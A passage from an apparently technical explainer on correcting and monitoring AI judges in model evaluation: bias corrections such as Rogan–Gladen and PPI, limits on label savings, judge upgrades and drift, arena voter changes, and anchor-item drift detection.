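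This judge overrates models with a true win rate below 75% and underrates those above it. It also shrinks the gaps between models, so a true difference of 10 points changes the judge's score by only 4. The adjustment for judges' mistakes in GDPval-AA, which turned an 80% win rate into 87.5% in the earlier example, uses the same formula with $q_0 = q_1 = 0.9$. But in its standard form, Crowd-BT estimates the judges' reliability from their verdicts, without human labels, so it can't detect a bias that all the judges share.

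The denominator, $J = q_0 + q_1 - 1$, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Dividing by a small $J$ magnifies every error in the estimates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance as

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{N} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2 q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \frac{\theta^2 q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right]$$

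where $N$ is the number of items with only a judge's verdict, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of human-labelled wins and losses. With 10,000 judged items and 400 labels (250 wins and 150 losses), the 62.5% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The 400 human labels alone would give a margin of under 5 points, so in this case the operator would do better to ignore the judge.

Lee and colleagues calculated that, when a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, the correction is worth using only if the judge is right at least 85% of the time. That threshold applies in the most favorable case, with unlimited judged items and a true win rate of 50%. On Chatbot Arena votes, none of the seven judges they tested was good enough, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons, GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

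*Noisy but Valid* (2026) proposes using the same relation to adjust a pass mark instead of a score. Suppose a company will release a model only if it fails at most 5% of safety tests. If the judge flags 85% of real failures and 10% of acceptable answers, it will flag $0.10 + 0.75 \times 0.05$, or 13.75%, of the answers from a model exactly at the limit. The company should therefore compare the judge's flag rate with 13.75%, and leave some room for error in the 85% and 10% estimates.

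### Adding the average gap

PPI doesn't need separate error rates. Suppose the judge grades 10,000 items and gives them an average score of 0.70. People grade another 400 items, drawn at random from the same pool, and the judge grades those too.

1. On the 400 items, the judge averages 0.71 and people average 0.62.
2. The average gap, human minus judge, is −0.09.
3. Adding the gap to the judge's average on the 10,000 items gives $0.70 - 0.09 = 0.61$.

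The result is 0.61 instead of the 0.62 from the human labels because the judge scored the labelled sample slightly higher than the rest, which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly better work.

How much this improves on the human labels alone depends on how often the judge and people disagree. If $d$ is the share of items on which they disagree, $g$ the average gap and $m$ the number of labelled items, the variance is

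$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}}) = \frac{p(1-p)}{N} + \frac{d - g^2}{m}$$

while the variance from the labels alone is $\theta(1-\theta)/m$. With $\theta = 0.62$, the numerator for the labels alone is 0.236. If judge and people disagree on 25% of items, $d - g^2$ is 0.242, so the plain correction gains nothing. At 15% it is 0.142, and the 400 labels are worth $400 \times 0.236/0.142$, or about 660. Allowing for the judge's own sampling error on 10,000 items reduces this to about 630.

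A tuned variant, PPI++, decides how much weight to give the judge:

$$\hat\theta = \bar{Y}_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\,(\bar{J}_{\text{unlabelled}} - \bar{J}_{\text{labelled}})$$

Here $\bar Y$ is the human average, and the two $\bar J$ terms are the judge's averages. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the plain correction, and $\lambda = 0$ ignores the judge. The software sets $\lambda$ to minimise the variance. The resulting $\lambda$ is about 0.47 when the judge and people disagree on 25% of items and 0.70 when they disagree on 15%.

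| Judge and people disagree on | 400 labels are worth, with plain PPI | With PPI++ |
|---|---|---|
| 25% of items | 380 | 500 |
| 15% of items | 630 | 720 |

With enough labels, PPI++ should never do worse than the labels alone. With only a few, the estimate of $\lambda$ is itself unreliable.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples PPI always has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen when both use labels drawn at random from the same pool. For the judge with sensitivity 0.85 and specificity 0.55, the margin of error is about 10 points with Rogan–Gladen, 5.0 with plain PPI, and 4.3 with PPI++, the tuned version. The human labels alone give 4.7, so only PPI++ improves on them, and only slightly.

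Leaderboards need ratings as well as averages. Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *AutoEval Done Right*, extended PPI to rankings from paired comparisons. In general terms, the software looks for the Bradley–Terry strengths $\xi$ that minimise

$$L_{\text{human}}(\xi) + \lambda\left[L_{\text{judge}}^{\text{unlabelled}}(\xi) - L_{\text{judge}}^{\text{labelled}}(\xi)\right]$$

where each $L$ measures how badly the strengths predict a set of verdicts. The judge's many verdicts make the ratings more precise, and subtracting its verdicts on the labelled pairs removes its bias. The corrected ratings are still relative and still need an anchor, but they are estimates of what human graders would have decided.

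### Why correction saves at most half the labels

Judging more items with the same judge soon stops helping. In the example with 15% disagreement, going from 10,000 judged items to a million would raise the value of the 400 labels only from about 720 to 744. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that no unbiased method can multiply the value of randomly chosen labels by more than

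$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. They then proved that $\rho^2$ is at most ½ if the judge's verdicts on a model are right no more often than the model's own answers are. In that case the labels are worth at most twice their number, so correction saves at most half of them.

A model that gets 90 of 100 answers right shows why. A judge that is also right 90% of the time makes 10 mistakes, as many as there are wrong answers to find. What the judge is worth depends on where it makes them:

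- If it passes every answer, it is right 90 times but says nothing about which answers are wrong, so the labels gain nothing.
- If it catches five of the wrong answers and rejects five good ones, each label is worth 1.25.
- If it catches all ten wrong answers and rejects ten good ones, each label is worth 1.8. This is the best it can do with 10 mistakes.

As the model and judge both approach perfect accuracy, the best case approaches 2 but never passes it.

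Dorner and colleagues then measured how much judges could reduce the number of human labels needed in practice. On MMLU, the possible reduction was less than twofold, and often far less, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbots' answers, it was less than twofold for all six models. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helped somewhat. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the reduction was slightly more than twofold for Llama 3 70B, but not for the stronger Claude 3.5.

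The limit applies most directly to the newest models, because people outside the lab may not have a better model to judge them with. GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of its GDPval comparisons with professionals, while GDPval's automated grader agreed with experts only 66% of the time. If the grader agreed with experts no more often on GPT-5.5's work, no correction could save more than half the labels. GDPval needs roughly 2,000 expert hours per model, so at least about 1,000 would remain. Halving the hours would be worthwhile, but grading every new model would still be expensive.

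There are some ways around the limit. Checking an answer can be easier than producing one, for example when the judge has a reference solution or can run the code. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the ceiling on PPI's gain rises to a factor of four. The theorem also doesn't cover very hard tasks, because a judge can easily be right more often than a model that fails most of them. But AI judges without reference answers can overrate models most on these tasks, so the operator still has to measure the judge's accuracy there. Dorner and colleagues also tried choosing items more carefully, by dividing them into groups and correcting each group separately, but this rarely gained more than a factor of two over human labels divided the same way.

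### High agreement doesn't make raw scores safe

Operators often skip the correction because their judge agrees with people most of the time, but a judge with high agreement can still be substantially biased. A judge that agrees with people on 90% of items could score one model 10 percentage points too high and another 10 points too low. Without further assumptions, its ranking of two models is guaranteed to be correct only if their true scores differ by more than 20 points.

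Dorner and colleagues also describe a case in which an accurate judge ranks models in exactly the reverse order. Suppose the judge's answers to yes-or-no questions serve as the answer key, and every competitor is right wherever the judge is right. The competitors then differ only on the questions the judge gets wrong. On those questions, the judge marks correct answers as wrong, so the best model comes last.

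Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested agreement as a safeguard in simulations, using a new open-source package called evalstats. When two systems are equally good, a standard significance test should report a difference 5% of the time. With raw scores from a biased judge it did so much more often, and for most measures of agreement on five-point grades, the risk was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect". A likely reason is that a judge with little random error measures its own bias very precisely. For pass/fail grades, better agreement did reduce the risk, but one judge with a Cohen's $\kappa$ of 0.81 still produced false differences 37% of the time. (Cohen's $\kappa$ measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as the maximum.)

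A test on real essays gave a similar result. Arawjo took 860 essays by students learning English, on four topics to which trained raters had given nearly equal average grades (3.06 to 3.15 out of 5). Six AI judges from different companies also graded the essays. Their combined grades agreed with the raters reasonably well ($\kappa = 0.66$ on a sample of 30 essays per topic), but were too high for essays about being busy and slightly too low for those about distance learning. A test on the uncorrected AI grades found a significant difference between topics ($p = 0.0002$). After a PPI correction based on the 30 labelled essays per topic, the difference was no longer significant ($p = 0.31$). When Arawjo repeated the correction with 300 random samples, it produced a false difference in 5% of them, which is the expected rate.

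Arawjo also gives a formula for how many human labels the tuned method is worth:

$$m_{\text{effective}} = \frac{m}{1-\rho^2(1-m/N_{\text{total}})}$$

$N_{\text{total}}$ includes the labelled items. On this basis, Arawjo recommends using a judge only if $\rho^2$ is at least 0.4, which makes each label worth about 1.5 labels without a judge, and dropping the judge if $\rho^2$ is below 0.2. The invented judge that disagreed with people on 25% of items has a $\rho^2$ of 0.21, only just above the level for dropping it. At 15% disagreement, its $\rho^2$ is 0.46, which meets the recommended minimum. Small projects gain little even from an adequate judge. With 30 labels among 300 items and a $\rho^2$ of 0.4, the judge's grades are worth about 17 extra labels, and collecting those labels may cost less than setting up the judge.

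### Labels from the wrong items

PPI is unbiased only if the labelled items are a random sample of those the judge graded. Operators often have other labels, such as those from user complaints or from cases where two judges disagreed, but these are not a random sample. Suppose the judge overrates answers by 9 points on average but long answers by 15, and the 400 labels all come from long answers. The correction would then give 0.55 instead of 0.61, and its error bars would not reflect this bias.

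Drawing the sample before anyone looks at the judge's scores avoids this. To compare models on shared tasks, people should grade every model's answer to each sampled task, so that differences in task difficulty cancel out. Arawjo advises at least 30 labels per model, and evalstats does not report corrected results with fewer than 15.

Operators also have to keep the labelled sample out of the judge's development and use separate labelled examples to tune its prompt. If somebody reads the disagreements and rewrites the prompt until the judge matches the labels, the judge will be more accurate on those 400 items than on the other 10,000, and the correction will be too small.

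### Labels from the wrong models

Labelling every new model is expensive, so operators may want to estimate the judge's bias once and apply it to later models. With PPI, this fails even if the judge hasn't changed. Suppose the judge with sensitivity 0.85 and specificity 0.55 grades an old model whose true win rate is 40%. It scores the model at 61%, which is 21 points too high. It then scores a new model, whose true win rate is 62.5%, at 70%. Subtracting the old model's 21 points gives 49%, which is 13.5 points too low.

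Rogan–Gladen gives the correct figure here, 62.5%, because the judge's error rates are the same for both models. Lee and colleagues recommend it because labels usually come from an earlier set of answers with a different share of good ones. But a judge's error rates often differ between models. If the judge's specificity on the new model's answers were 0.50 instead of 0.55, the correction would overrate the model by 4.7 points.

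*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly this can fail. Two AI judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with known answers. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher. Mistral Large, one of the judges, had a $J$ of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. The table shows its estimates of Gemma's lead.

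| Method | Estimated lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, labels from one model | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Sharing labels between the models made the raw result worse, and it still ranked the wrong model first with high confidence. Separate labels removed that false confidence, but because $J$ was near zero, the Rogan–Gladen interval was too wide to use. PPI++ ranked the right model first but overstated its lead, and its interval missed the true value. Fiedler also proved that PPI can't share labels safely. With another model's labels, PPI is unbiased only when $\lambda = 1/J$, which turns it into Rogan–Gladen.

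Fiedler recommends estimating $J$ for each model and checking whether the values differ before sharing labels. On mathematics questions, though, the two models' $J$ values weren't clearly different, and their true accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. With Mistral Large as the judge, Rogan–Gladen with shared labels still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, and the interval excluded zero.

A small check on a new model would reveal only a large change in $J$. With 50 good and 50 bad answers, the estimate for the example judge would have a margin of about 0.17 either way. Old corrections are therefore a poor basis for deciding which of two close models is better. Operators who can't afford labels for every model could correct only the scores that will be used to make a decision and mark the rest as uncorrected. They also need new labels whenever the judge changes.

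When a judge is much better at some kinds of task than others, one correction for the whole test may waste information. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into a single statistical model and can estimate them separately for different parts of the test, but each part then needs enough human labels of its own.

### When human raters disagree

All these corrections treat the human verdict as the truth. If people make random mistakes on 10% of items, a model with a true success rate of 80% gets a human score of $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1$, or 74%. PPI will then correct the judge's score towards 74%. The same mistakes shrink a true gap of 10 points between two models to 8.

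Combining several people's grades for each item reduces random mistakes but doesn't remove shared ones. Dorner and colleagues point out that crowd workers can be biased judges too, so the limit on how many expert labels can be saved applies to them as well as to AI judges. An operator can correct thousands of crowd workers' grades with a few hundred from experts, but if the crowd is no more accurate than the model being evaluated, this saves at most half the expert labels.

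Some disagreement comes from differences in strictness, and a rater model can estimate these. The *many-facet Rasch model* adds raters to the Rasch model. For a scale with several grades, the log-odds of giving grade $k$ instead of the one below it are

$$\ln\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

where $\theta_n$ is the quality of the piece of work, $\delta_i$ is how demanding criterion $i$ is, $\alpha_j$ is the severity of rater $j$, and $\tau_k$ is how hard it is to reach grade $k$. Take a report that an average expert would pass 70% of the time. An expert who is 0.5 units more severe would pass it 59% of the time. If the average expert grades one model and the severe expert another, equally good models will appear 11 points apart. The Rasch model can remove that difference as long as the experts have graded some of the same work.

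AI judges can be placed on the same scale as human raters. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) did this with 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions about hatefulness, from disrespect to calls for genocide. The study fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values from human ratings, then estimated the severity of nine language models, much as fixed-parameter calibration places new test-takers on an existing scale. All nine models flagged hateful features more readily than the median person. Across a larger set of 33 models, those with higher scores on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index tended to flag less readily (a correlation of 0.52), so replacing a judge with a more capable one may change how strict the grading is.

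A single severity value per judge didn't fully describe the differences. Of 90 combinations of model and question, 30 departed significantly from what the model's overall severity predicted. The language models readily called a comment hate speech but less readily said that it dehumanised people or called for violence. Their severity also depended on which group the comment was about. Reversing the order of the questions made four of the nine models significantly stricter, and GPT-OSS 120B's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers fell by almost half.

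Sachdeva and Boudol also built a scale from the language models' ratings alone. It ranked the comments similarly to the human scale (rank correlation 0.92), but it placed the most severe questions much further apart. An operator who checked only the ranking would have missed this difference. The study was about comments written by people, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to grading AI work.

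## Detecting drift and finding its source

Correcting a judge with human labels works only while the judge and the work it grades stay as they were when people labelled the sample. On a running leaderboard, they usually change. *Scale drift*, a change over time in what a given score means, can raise or lower a model's rating even if the model has not changed. Several causes can act at once, and the leaderboard shows only their combined effect. An operator who has saved the old prompts, answers and votes can separate the causes by changing one part of the system at a time and holding the rest fixed.

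| What may have changed | Check that isolates it |
|---|---|
| The judge | Have the current judge rescore saved answers, and compare with their old scores |
| The prompts | Fit ratings for each kind of prompt, then combine them in the old proportions |
| The voters | Show current voters pairs of answers from an earlier period, and compare the votes |
| The pool of opponents | Refit the current votes using only models that were present in both periods |
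| The anchor items | Compare each anchor's change in difficulty with that of the other anchors |
| The scoring rules | Run the old and new rules on the same data |

Suppose a frozen model's rating falls from 1420 to 1400 between March and June. Excluding the models that joined after March raises the June rating to 1412, so the newcomers account for 12 points. Also weighting the prompts in their March proportions raises it to 1417, so the change in prompts accounts for 5 points, which leaves 3 for voters and noise. Reversing the two steps might split the 17 points differently, because the newcomers may be especially good at the prompts that became common.

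To check whether voters are the source of drift, an operator can use the method that Huang and colleagues used to test how fragile rankings are, because it also identifies the votes behind a change of rank. If a few dozen votes caused two models to swap places, the operator can look at who cast them before concluding that tastes have changed.

Changes to the scoring rules are the easiest to isolate. In October 2026, Arena started using an AI judge instead of simple rules to detect agents' command-line errors. It also started counting errors per command instead of the turns an agent needed to recover. Many models' scores shifted. Arena promised to publish past scores under the new definition, which would let readers separate the effect of the definition from real changes in the models.

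### Three judge upgrades

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested whether newer versions of AI judges are stricter, as people who run them often expect. It compared old and new versions across three upgrades of open-weight models, and later two commercial pairs. Both versions scored the same research proposals, drawn from machine-learning conference submissions, with the same prompt. Forty-eight proposals served as anchors: 12 sound ones, 12 with known flaws and 24 ordinary ones. Another 220 to 300 proposals, chosen without regard to their flaws, showed how the versions compared on normal work.

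| Upgrade | Shift on anchors (SD) | Shift on other proposals (SD) | Rank agreement, old and new ($\tau$) | Share of top-30% selection that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 0.61 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 0.51 | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 0.18 | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.5 | 0.45 stricter | 0.73 stricter | 0.66 | 27% |

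The direction of the shift was unpredictable, and its size was often not the main problem. Zhang and Yang describe a judge's score for proposal $x$ as

$$s(x) = g\big(w \cdot z(x) + b\big)$$

where $z(x)$ is the judge's view of the proposal on criteria such as soundness and novelty, $w$ is the weight it gives each criterion, $b$ is its general leniency, and $g$ turns the total into a grade. An upgrade can change any of these, and each change needs a different remedy:

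- **Moved origin.** If only $b$ changes, every proposal moves by the same amount before $g$ is applied, and their order stays the same. The operator can calibrate, using anchors scored by both versions to convert old scores into new ones.
- **Changed order.** If $w$ changes, two proposals that tied under the old judge can get different scores from the new one. No formula applied to the old scores can reproduce that, so the operator has to rescore everything or keep the old judge.
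- **Lost resolution.** If $g$ flattens, good and bad proposals get nearly the same grade. The operator should not use the new judge, at least with that prompt.

Mistral's scores varied less after the upgrade, with 93% of the proposals getting the same score. At most 7% could rank higher, so the software's tie-breaking rule filled at least three-quarters of the top 30%. The judge could still tell the proposals apart, since it wrote specific comments on each and listed more defects in flawed anchors than in sound ones, but its final scores no longer reflected those differences. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning cut the share of anchors on a single score from 90% to between 50% and 73%. The same upgrade didn't cause this problem on a set of code reviews, so an operator has to test each kind of task separately.

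The 59% overstates the upgrade's effect, because judges don't fully reproduce their own selections. When Zhang and Yang ran the old Mistral judge a second time, 38% of its top-30% selection changed. Beyond this noise, they attribute about 14 percentage points of change to the Mistral upgrade, 12 to Qwen's and 35 to Gemma's. A check of consistency alone would have ranked the new Mistral judge first of the six, even though it was broken, because only 3% of its selection changed on a second run. The selection changed so little because the same rule broke the same ties both times.

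The new version of Gemma ranked the proposals differently from the old one. It was 0.80 SD stricter on the third of proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest, but 0.43 SD more lenient on the top third. The old scores predicted the new ones better unconverted than after conversion with any formula fitted to the anchors. Yet of the six judges, the new Gemma agreed best with the reviewers' ratings of soundness (a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the others). An upgrade can therefore improve a judge's agreement with human reviewers while making its new scores no longer comparable with its old ones.

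These judges graded one proposal at a time. In a paired comparison, the same judge grades both answers, so a moved origin largely cancels, but the other two failures remain. Suppose an operator derives wins from separate grades, as WildBench does, and 86% of pairs now tie, as they did with the new Mistral. A model that used to win 80% of its comparisons would score about 54%, and its lead would shrink from 241 points to 29. If all the gaps on a leaderboard narrow on the day the judge changes, lost resolution is the likely cause.

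### Why the anchors and the ordinary proposals disagreed

Gemma's shift was 0.30 SD on the anchors but 0.11 SD on the other proposals. One likely reason is that the two sets had different mixes of weak and strong proposals. The new version was stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so its average shift depends on the proportion of each. Using the shifts given above for the lowest and highest thirds, and a shift of 0.20 SD toward leniency for the middle third, the new version would be 0.06 SD stricter on average for an even mix. If half the proposals were weak and a quarter came from each of the other groups, it would be 0.24 SD stricter.

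The units also differ. Zhang and Yang divided each shift by the spread of scores in its own set, and the old Gemma's scores for the anchors fell in a narrow range, so the same change in points produces a larger reported shift for the anchors. Chance may have contributed too, since the 95% intervals overlap (0.01 to 0.61 for the anchors, −0.03 to 0.26 for the others). The GPT upgrade shows that anchors can also understate a shift.

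Testing bodies know this problem from *trend scoring*, in which, as NAEP describes it, current scorers mark answers that were already scored in an earlier assessment. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) shows how the choice of answers can create apparent drift. If a second scorer gives 1 and 2 equally often, whatever the first score was, the average stays the same when half of the chosen answers first received a 1 and half a 2. But the second scorer looks 0.4 points stricter if 90% first received a 2, and 0.3 points more lenient if 80% first received a 1. Donoghue and Sgammato therefore compare scores separately at each original grade, and against a second scoring from the first occasion. They point out that the same issues arise when one automated scoring engine replaces another.

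NCES, the US statistics agency responsible for NAEP, also judges drift against ordinary disagreement between scorers. On questions worth two or three points, agreement between this year's scorers and the previous ones should be within 8 percentage points of the agreement among the previous scorers. Human scoring can be quite stable over time. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that scorers' accumulated drift moved students' results by less than one point on scales several hundred points wide. An upgrade replaces an AI judge all at once, which rarely happens to a large group of human scorers.

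### An audit of about 200 calls

Zhang and Yang propose a short test before a new judge scores anything important. Scoring 48 anchors twice with each version takes 192 calls, and the operator then asks three questions in order:

1. Do more than half of the new judge's scores fall on one value, or are sound and flawed anchors less than 0.30 SD apart? If so, don't deploy it.
2. Is the rank agreement between the versions lower than each version's agreement with itself? If so, rescore the old items or keep the old judge.
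3. Do the versions disagree about whether an anchor passes in more than 10% of cases? If so, calibrate.

About 24 anchors are enough for a working judge, provided they include both sound and flawed items. Zhang and Yang settled their cut-offs for separation and pass/fail disagreement after seeing most of their data, so the two commercial pairs are a better test of them. Under those cut-offs, both pairs needed calibration. On the GPT pair, calibration cut pass/fail disagreement on ordinary proposals from 33% to 19%. It could not change which proposals made the top 30%, because this kind of conversion never reorders them.

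The answer to the second question would have been different for GPT, because its two versions' rankings of the anchors agreed less with each other ($\tau = 0.85$) than each version's did with itself (about 0.9). All three open-weight upgrades failed the same test, so none of the four upgrades merely shifted the zero point of the scale. Operators who publish ranks should therefore plan to rescore after an upgrade. Switching to a different family of judge is riskier. Across 12 such swaps among the open-weight judges, 40% to 77% of the top-30% selection changed.

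### Monitoring the judge continuously

Providers can also change a judge without telling anyone. A team that uses it to monitor a product will see scores fall and won't know whether the product got worse or the judge got stricter. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, describes a way to distinguish the two:

1. Before monitoring starts, set aside some answers with human grades (Li used 200) and record the judge's average gap from those grades.
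2. After every fifth item in the live stream, draw one of these anchors at random and have the current judge grade it again.
3. Bet on whether the gap has moved from its original average, and raise an alarm when the winnings pass a threshold.
4. Compare the timing of this alarm with that of a separate alarm on the product's scores.

If $y$ is the judge's grade and $h$ the human grade, both between 0 and 1, the rescaled gap is $g = (y - h + 1)/2$. An imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1, and each anchor multiplies it by

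$$e_i = 1 + \lambda_i\,(q_0 - g_i)$$

Here $q_0$ is the original average gap and $\lambda_i$ is the stake, which depends only on earlier anchors. If the judge hasn't changed, the bet is fair, so the wealth doesn't grow on average. By a theorem Jean Ville proved in 1939, the chance that the wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$, however often anyone checks. If the judge becomes stricter, $g$ falls and the wealth grows. A bet in the other direction detects a more lenient judge.

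Two bets for each of five grading criteria make ten bets, so keeping the total false-alarm risk at 10% requires a threshold of $10/0.1 = 100$. Suppose $q_0$ is 0.50, every gap drops to 0.45, and $\lambda$ is 1. The wealth then grows by 5% per anchor and passes 100 after 95 anchors, or about 475 items. Real gaps vary, and the software adjusts the stake as data comes in.

The common alternative is a rolling z-test, which compares the latest results with the baseline at the 5% significance level each time a new result arrives. Each check adds another chance of a false alarm, and 27 independent checks would have a 75% chance of raising at least one. In Li's simulations on graded chatbot answers, the rolling test raised false alarms on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed, compared with 3% for the betting test. On summaries of online posts, the figures were 67% and 3%. Page–Hinkley, an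 older method, kept false alarms to 8% on the chatbot answers but caught the subtler of two real judge changes in only 8% of runs.

To decide whether drift comes from the judge or the product, the operator chooses a waiting period of $W$ items. The operator attributes the drift to the judge if the anchor alarm sounds before the product alarm or no more than $W$ items after it, and to the product otherwise. The reasoning is that a worse product cannot affect frozen anchors, so only a change in the judge can shift their scores.

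The subtler change was a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised average scores by at most 0.07. The monitor detected it in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and 50 of 60 on summaries, and never attributed it to the product. This is partly because the product alarm reacts only to falling scores. A stricter prompt for the same judge was a harder test because it lowered scores and could set off both alarms. With $W = 300$, Li's rule correctly identified the judge as the source in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in all 120 on summaries.

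In half of those runs the product had also got worse, but the rule still flags only the judge. After a judge alarm, the team has to re-establish the judge's baseline and then test the product again. Having too few anchors can be worse than having none. With 50 anchors and one check every 20 items, the rule flagged the product in 48 of 60 runs after a large artificial shift in the judge, because the product alarm went off long before the anchor alarm. The full set-up costs about 64% as much as grading every item with the expensive judge.

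The runs reuse about 1,500 items from each dataset and cover two real judge changes, so they are limited evidence of how other changes would look. The monitor also tracks only the average gap, which could stay the same if a judge became stricter on weak answers and more lenient on strong ones, as Gemma did. Separate bets for anchors that people graded low and anchors they graded high would help, but each group would need enough anchors.

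### When the voters and prompts change

An arena's users and their requests change constantly. In 2025, for example, a popular image generator drew visitors who asked for pictures in a part of Arena where the models couldn't produce any, and Arena had to filter those requests out.

Arena made a larger change on 12 May 2026, when it began to count votes from battles that started as direct chats, in which a visitor talks to one model. Since March, it had been turning 10% of these chats into battles between two models drawn at random, and it planned to add the votes from the previous two months gradually. The new battles start partway through a conversation and have longer and harder prompts, with more coding. They also contain no ties, because Arena discards the battles that visitors skip.

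The new votes were biased towards the left-hand answer and towards models from the company whose model had written the earlier turns. Arena began correcting for both biases that month by adding a term for each to its Bradley–Terry fit, as it had done for style. It names the terms but doesn't say exactly how it codes them. With A on the left, a natural version adds $\beta_1 d + \beta_2 o$ to $\xi_A - \xi_B$. Here $d$ is 1 for a battle from a direct chat and 0 otherwise, and $o$ is 1 if only A's company made the earlier model, −1 if only B's did, and 0 otherwise. If the left-hand answer won 53% of direct-chat battles between equal models, $\beta_1$ would be 0.12, or about 21 Elo points.

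If the site places models at random, the left-hand bias helps every model about equally often, but the company bias favors companies whose models write more of the direct chats. A company whose models write 40% of those chats would have the advantage in about 40% of its models' new battles, while a company with 2% would rarely have it. Without the second term, a company's popularity in direct chat would have raised its models' ratings on the leaderboard.

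The term may also remove some real quality if a model is better at continuing work that a sibling began. Neither term corrects for the new mix of prompts, which can favour models strong at coding. The extra votes also narrow the confidence intervals, so the ratings become more precise estimates of a slightly different quantity. An operator making such a change can fit the ratings for each kind of prompt with and without the new votes, and publish the differences.

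### Anchor questions that become easier

*Item parameter drift* is a change over time in a question's difficulty or discrimination, a form of differential item functioning in which the groups are test-takers from different dates. The usual check links two editions of a test through their shared questions, called anchors, and looks for anchors that lie far from the linking line. On the Duolingo English Test, Jewsbury and colleagues fit a provisional mean–sigma link, drop the tenth of anchors that fit worst, and refit, for up to five rounds. Five full rounds would leave 59 of 100 anchors. Duolingo has enough questions to lose that many, but most AI benchmarks would run short of anchors.

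Other testing programmes set a limit on how far an anchor may move. *How much item drift is too much?* traces a common limit of 0.5 logits to work from the 1970s, which found that smaller random movements hardly affect a test. But leaks consistently make questions easier. If every anchor became 0.4 logits easier for new models, none would exceed the limit, but the new models' ratings would rise by about 70 Elo points. An operator should therefore look for outliers and also check the average movement against fresh questions, as in the leak test.

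Looking for outliers can also flag questions that haven't drifted. Suppose 30 of 100 anchors leak and become one logit easier, while the other 70 don't change. The average difficulty falls by 0.3 logits, so after linking on the average, the leaked anchors appear 0.7 easier and the unchanged ones 0.3 harder. Simulations in *Investigating Drift Displacement in Rasch Item Calibrations* produced this false drift in every condition, and it grew with the share of drifting items. A robust z-score reduces the problem by measuring each anchor's movement from the median, but *Finding Stability* (2022), from the testing organisation ACT, cites an estimate that this method wrongly flags 8% to 13% of stable items. It argues that the accuracy of the final conversion matters more than flagging exactly the right questions. Operators can therefore compute the link with and without the flagged anchors. If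 the scores barely differ, it hardly matters which anchors drifted.

Drift is also hard to detect on AI leaderboards because few new models arrive in each period. *Recovering Stranded Discrimination in Knowledge Tracing* (2026) examined records from an online tutoring system in which a typical question had about five answers per period. With so few answers, a change would have been detectable only if the share of correct answers had jumped from 50% to 92% in one period. A benchmark that tests five new models a quarter has much the same problem. Running each model many times doesn't solve it, because the runs share the same training data.

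Evidence can accumulate over several periods, however. *Analytics for Quality Assurance for Item Pools (AQuAP)* (2026) recommends tools such as a CUSUM chart, which keeps a running total:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + u_t - k)$$

Here $u_t$ is how much easier than expected, in standard errors, the question was in period $t$, and $k$ is an allowance for noise. With $k = 0.5$ and an alarm at 4, a question that is always one standard error too easy would set off the alarm after eight periods, or two years of quarterly editions. Tracking questions from the same source as a group is faster, because a leak usually affects them together.

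### What frozen anchors cannot detect

A judge can become less accurate without changing. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) defines judge drift as a fixed judge's loss of agreement with the intended human standard when the cases it grades change. Suppose a judge is right about 90% of short answers and 60% of long reports. If reports grow from 10% to 60% of the work, the judge's overall accuracy falls from 87% to 72%. Anchors with the old mix would still show 87%, and Li's monitor would raise no alarm or attribute the problem to the product.

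Fresh human grades on a random sample of current work would reveal this drift. In tests on online-shopping conversations, Kleinkop and colleagues used such feedback to rewrite the judge's prompt. This could restore the judge's agreement with people, but no single method or schedule was best for both judges they tried. As far as the scoring scale is concerned, a rewritten prompt is a new judge and needs the same audit as an upgrade.

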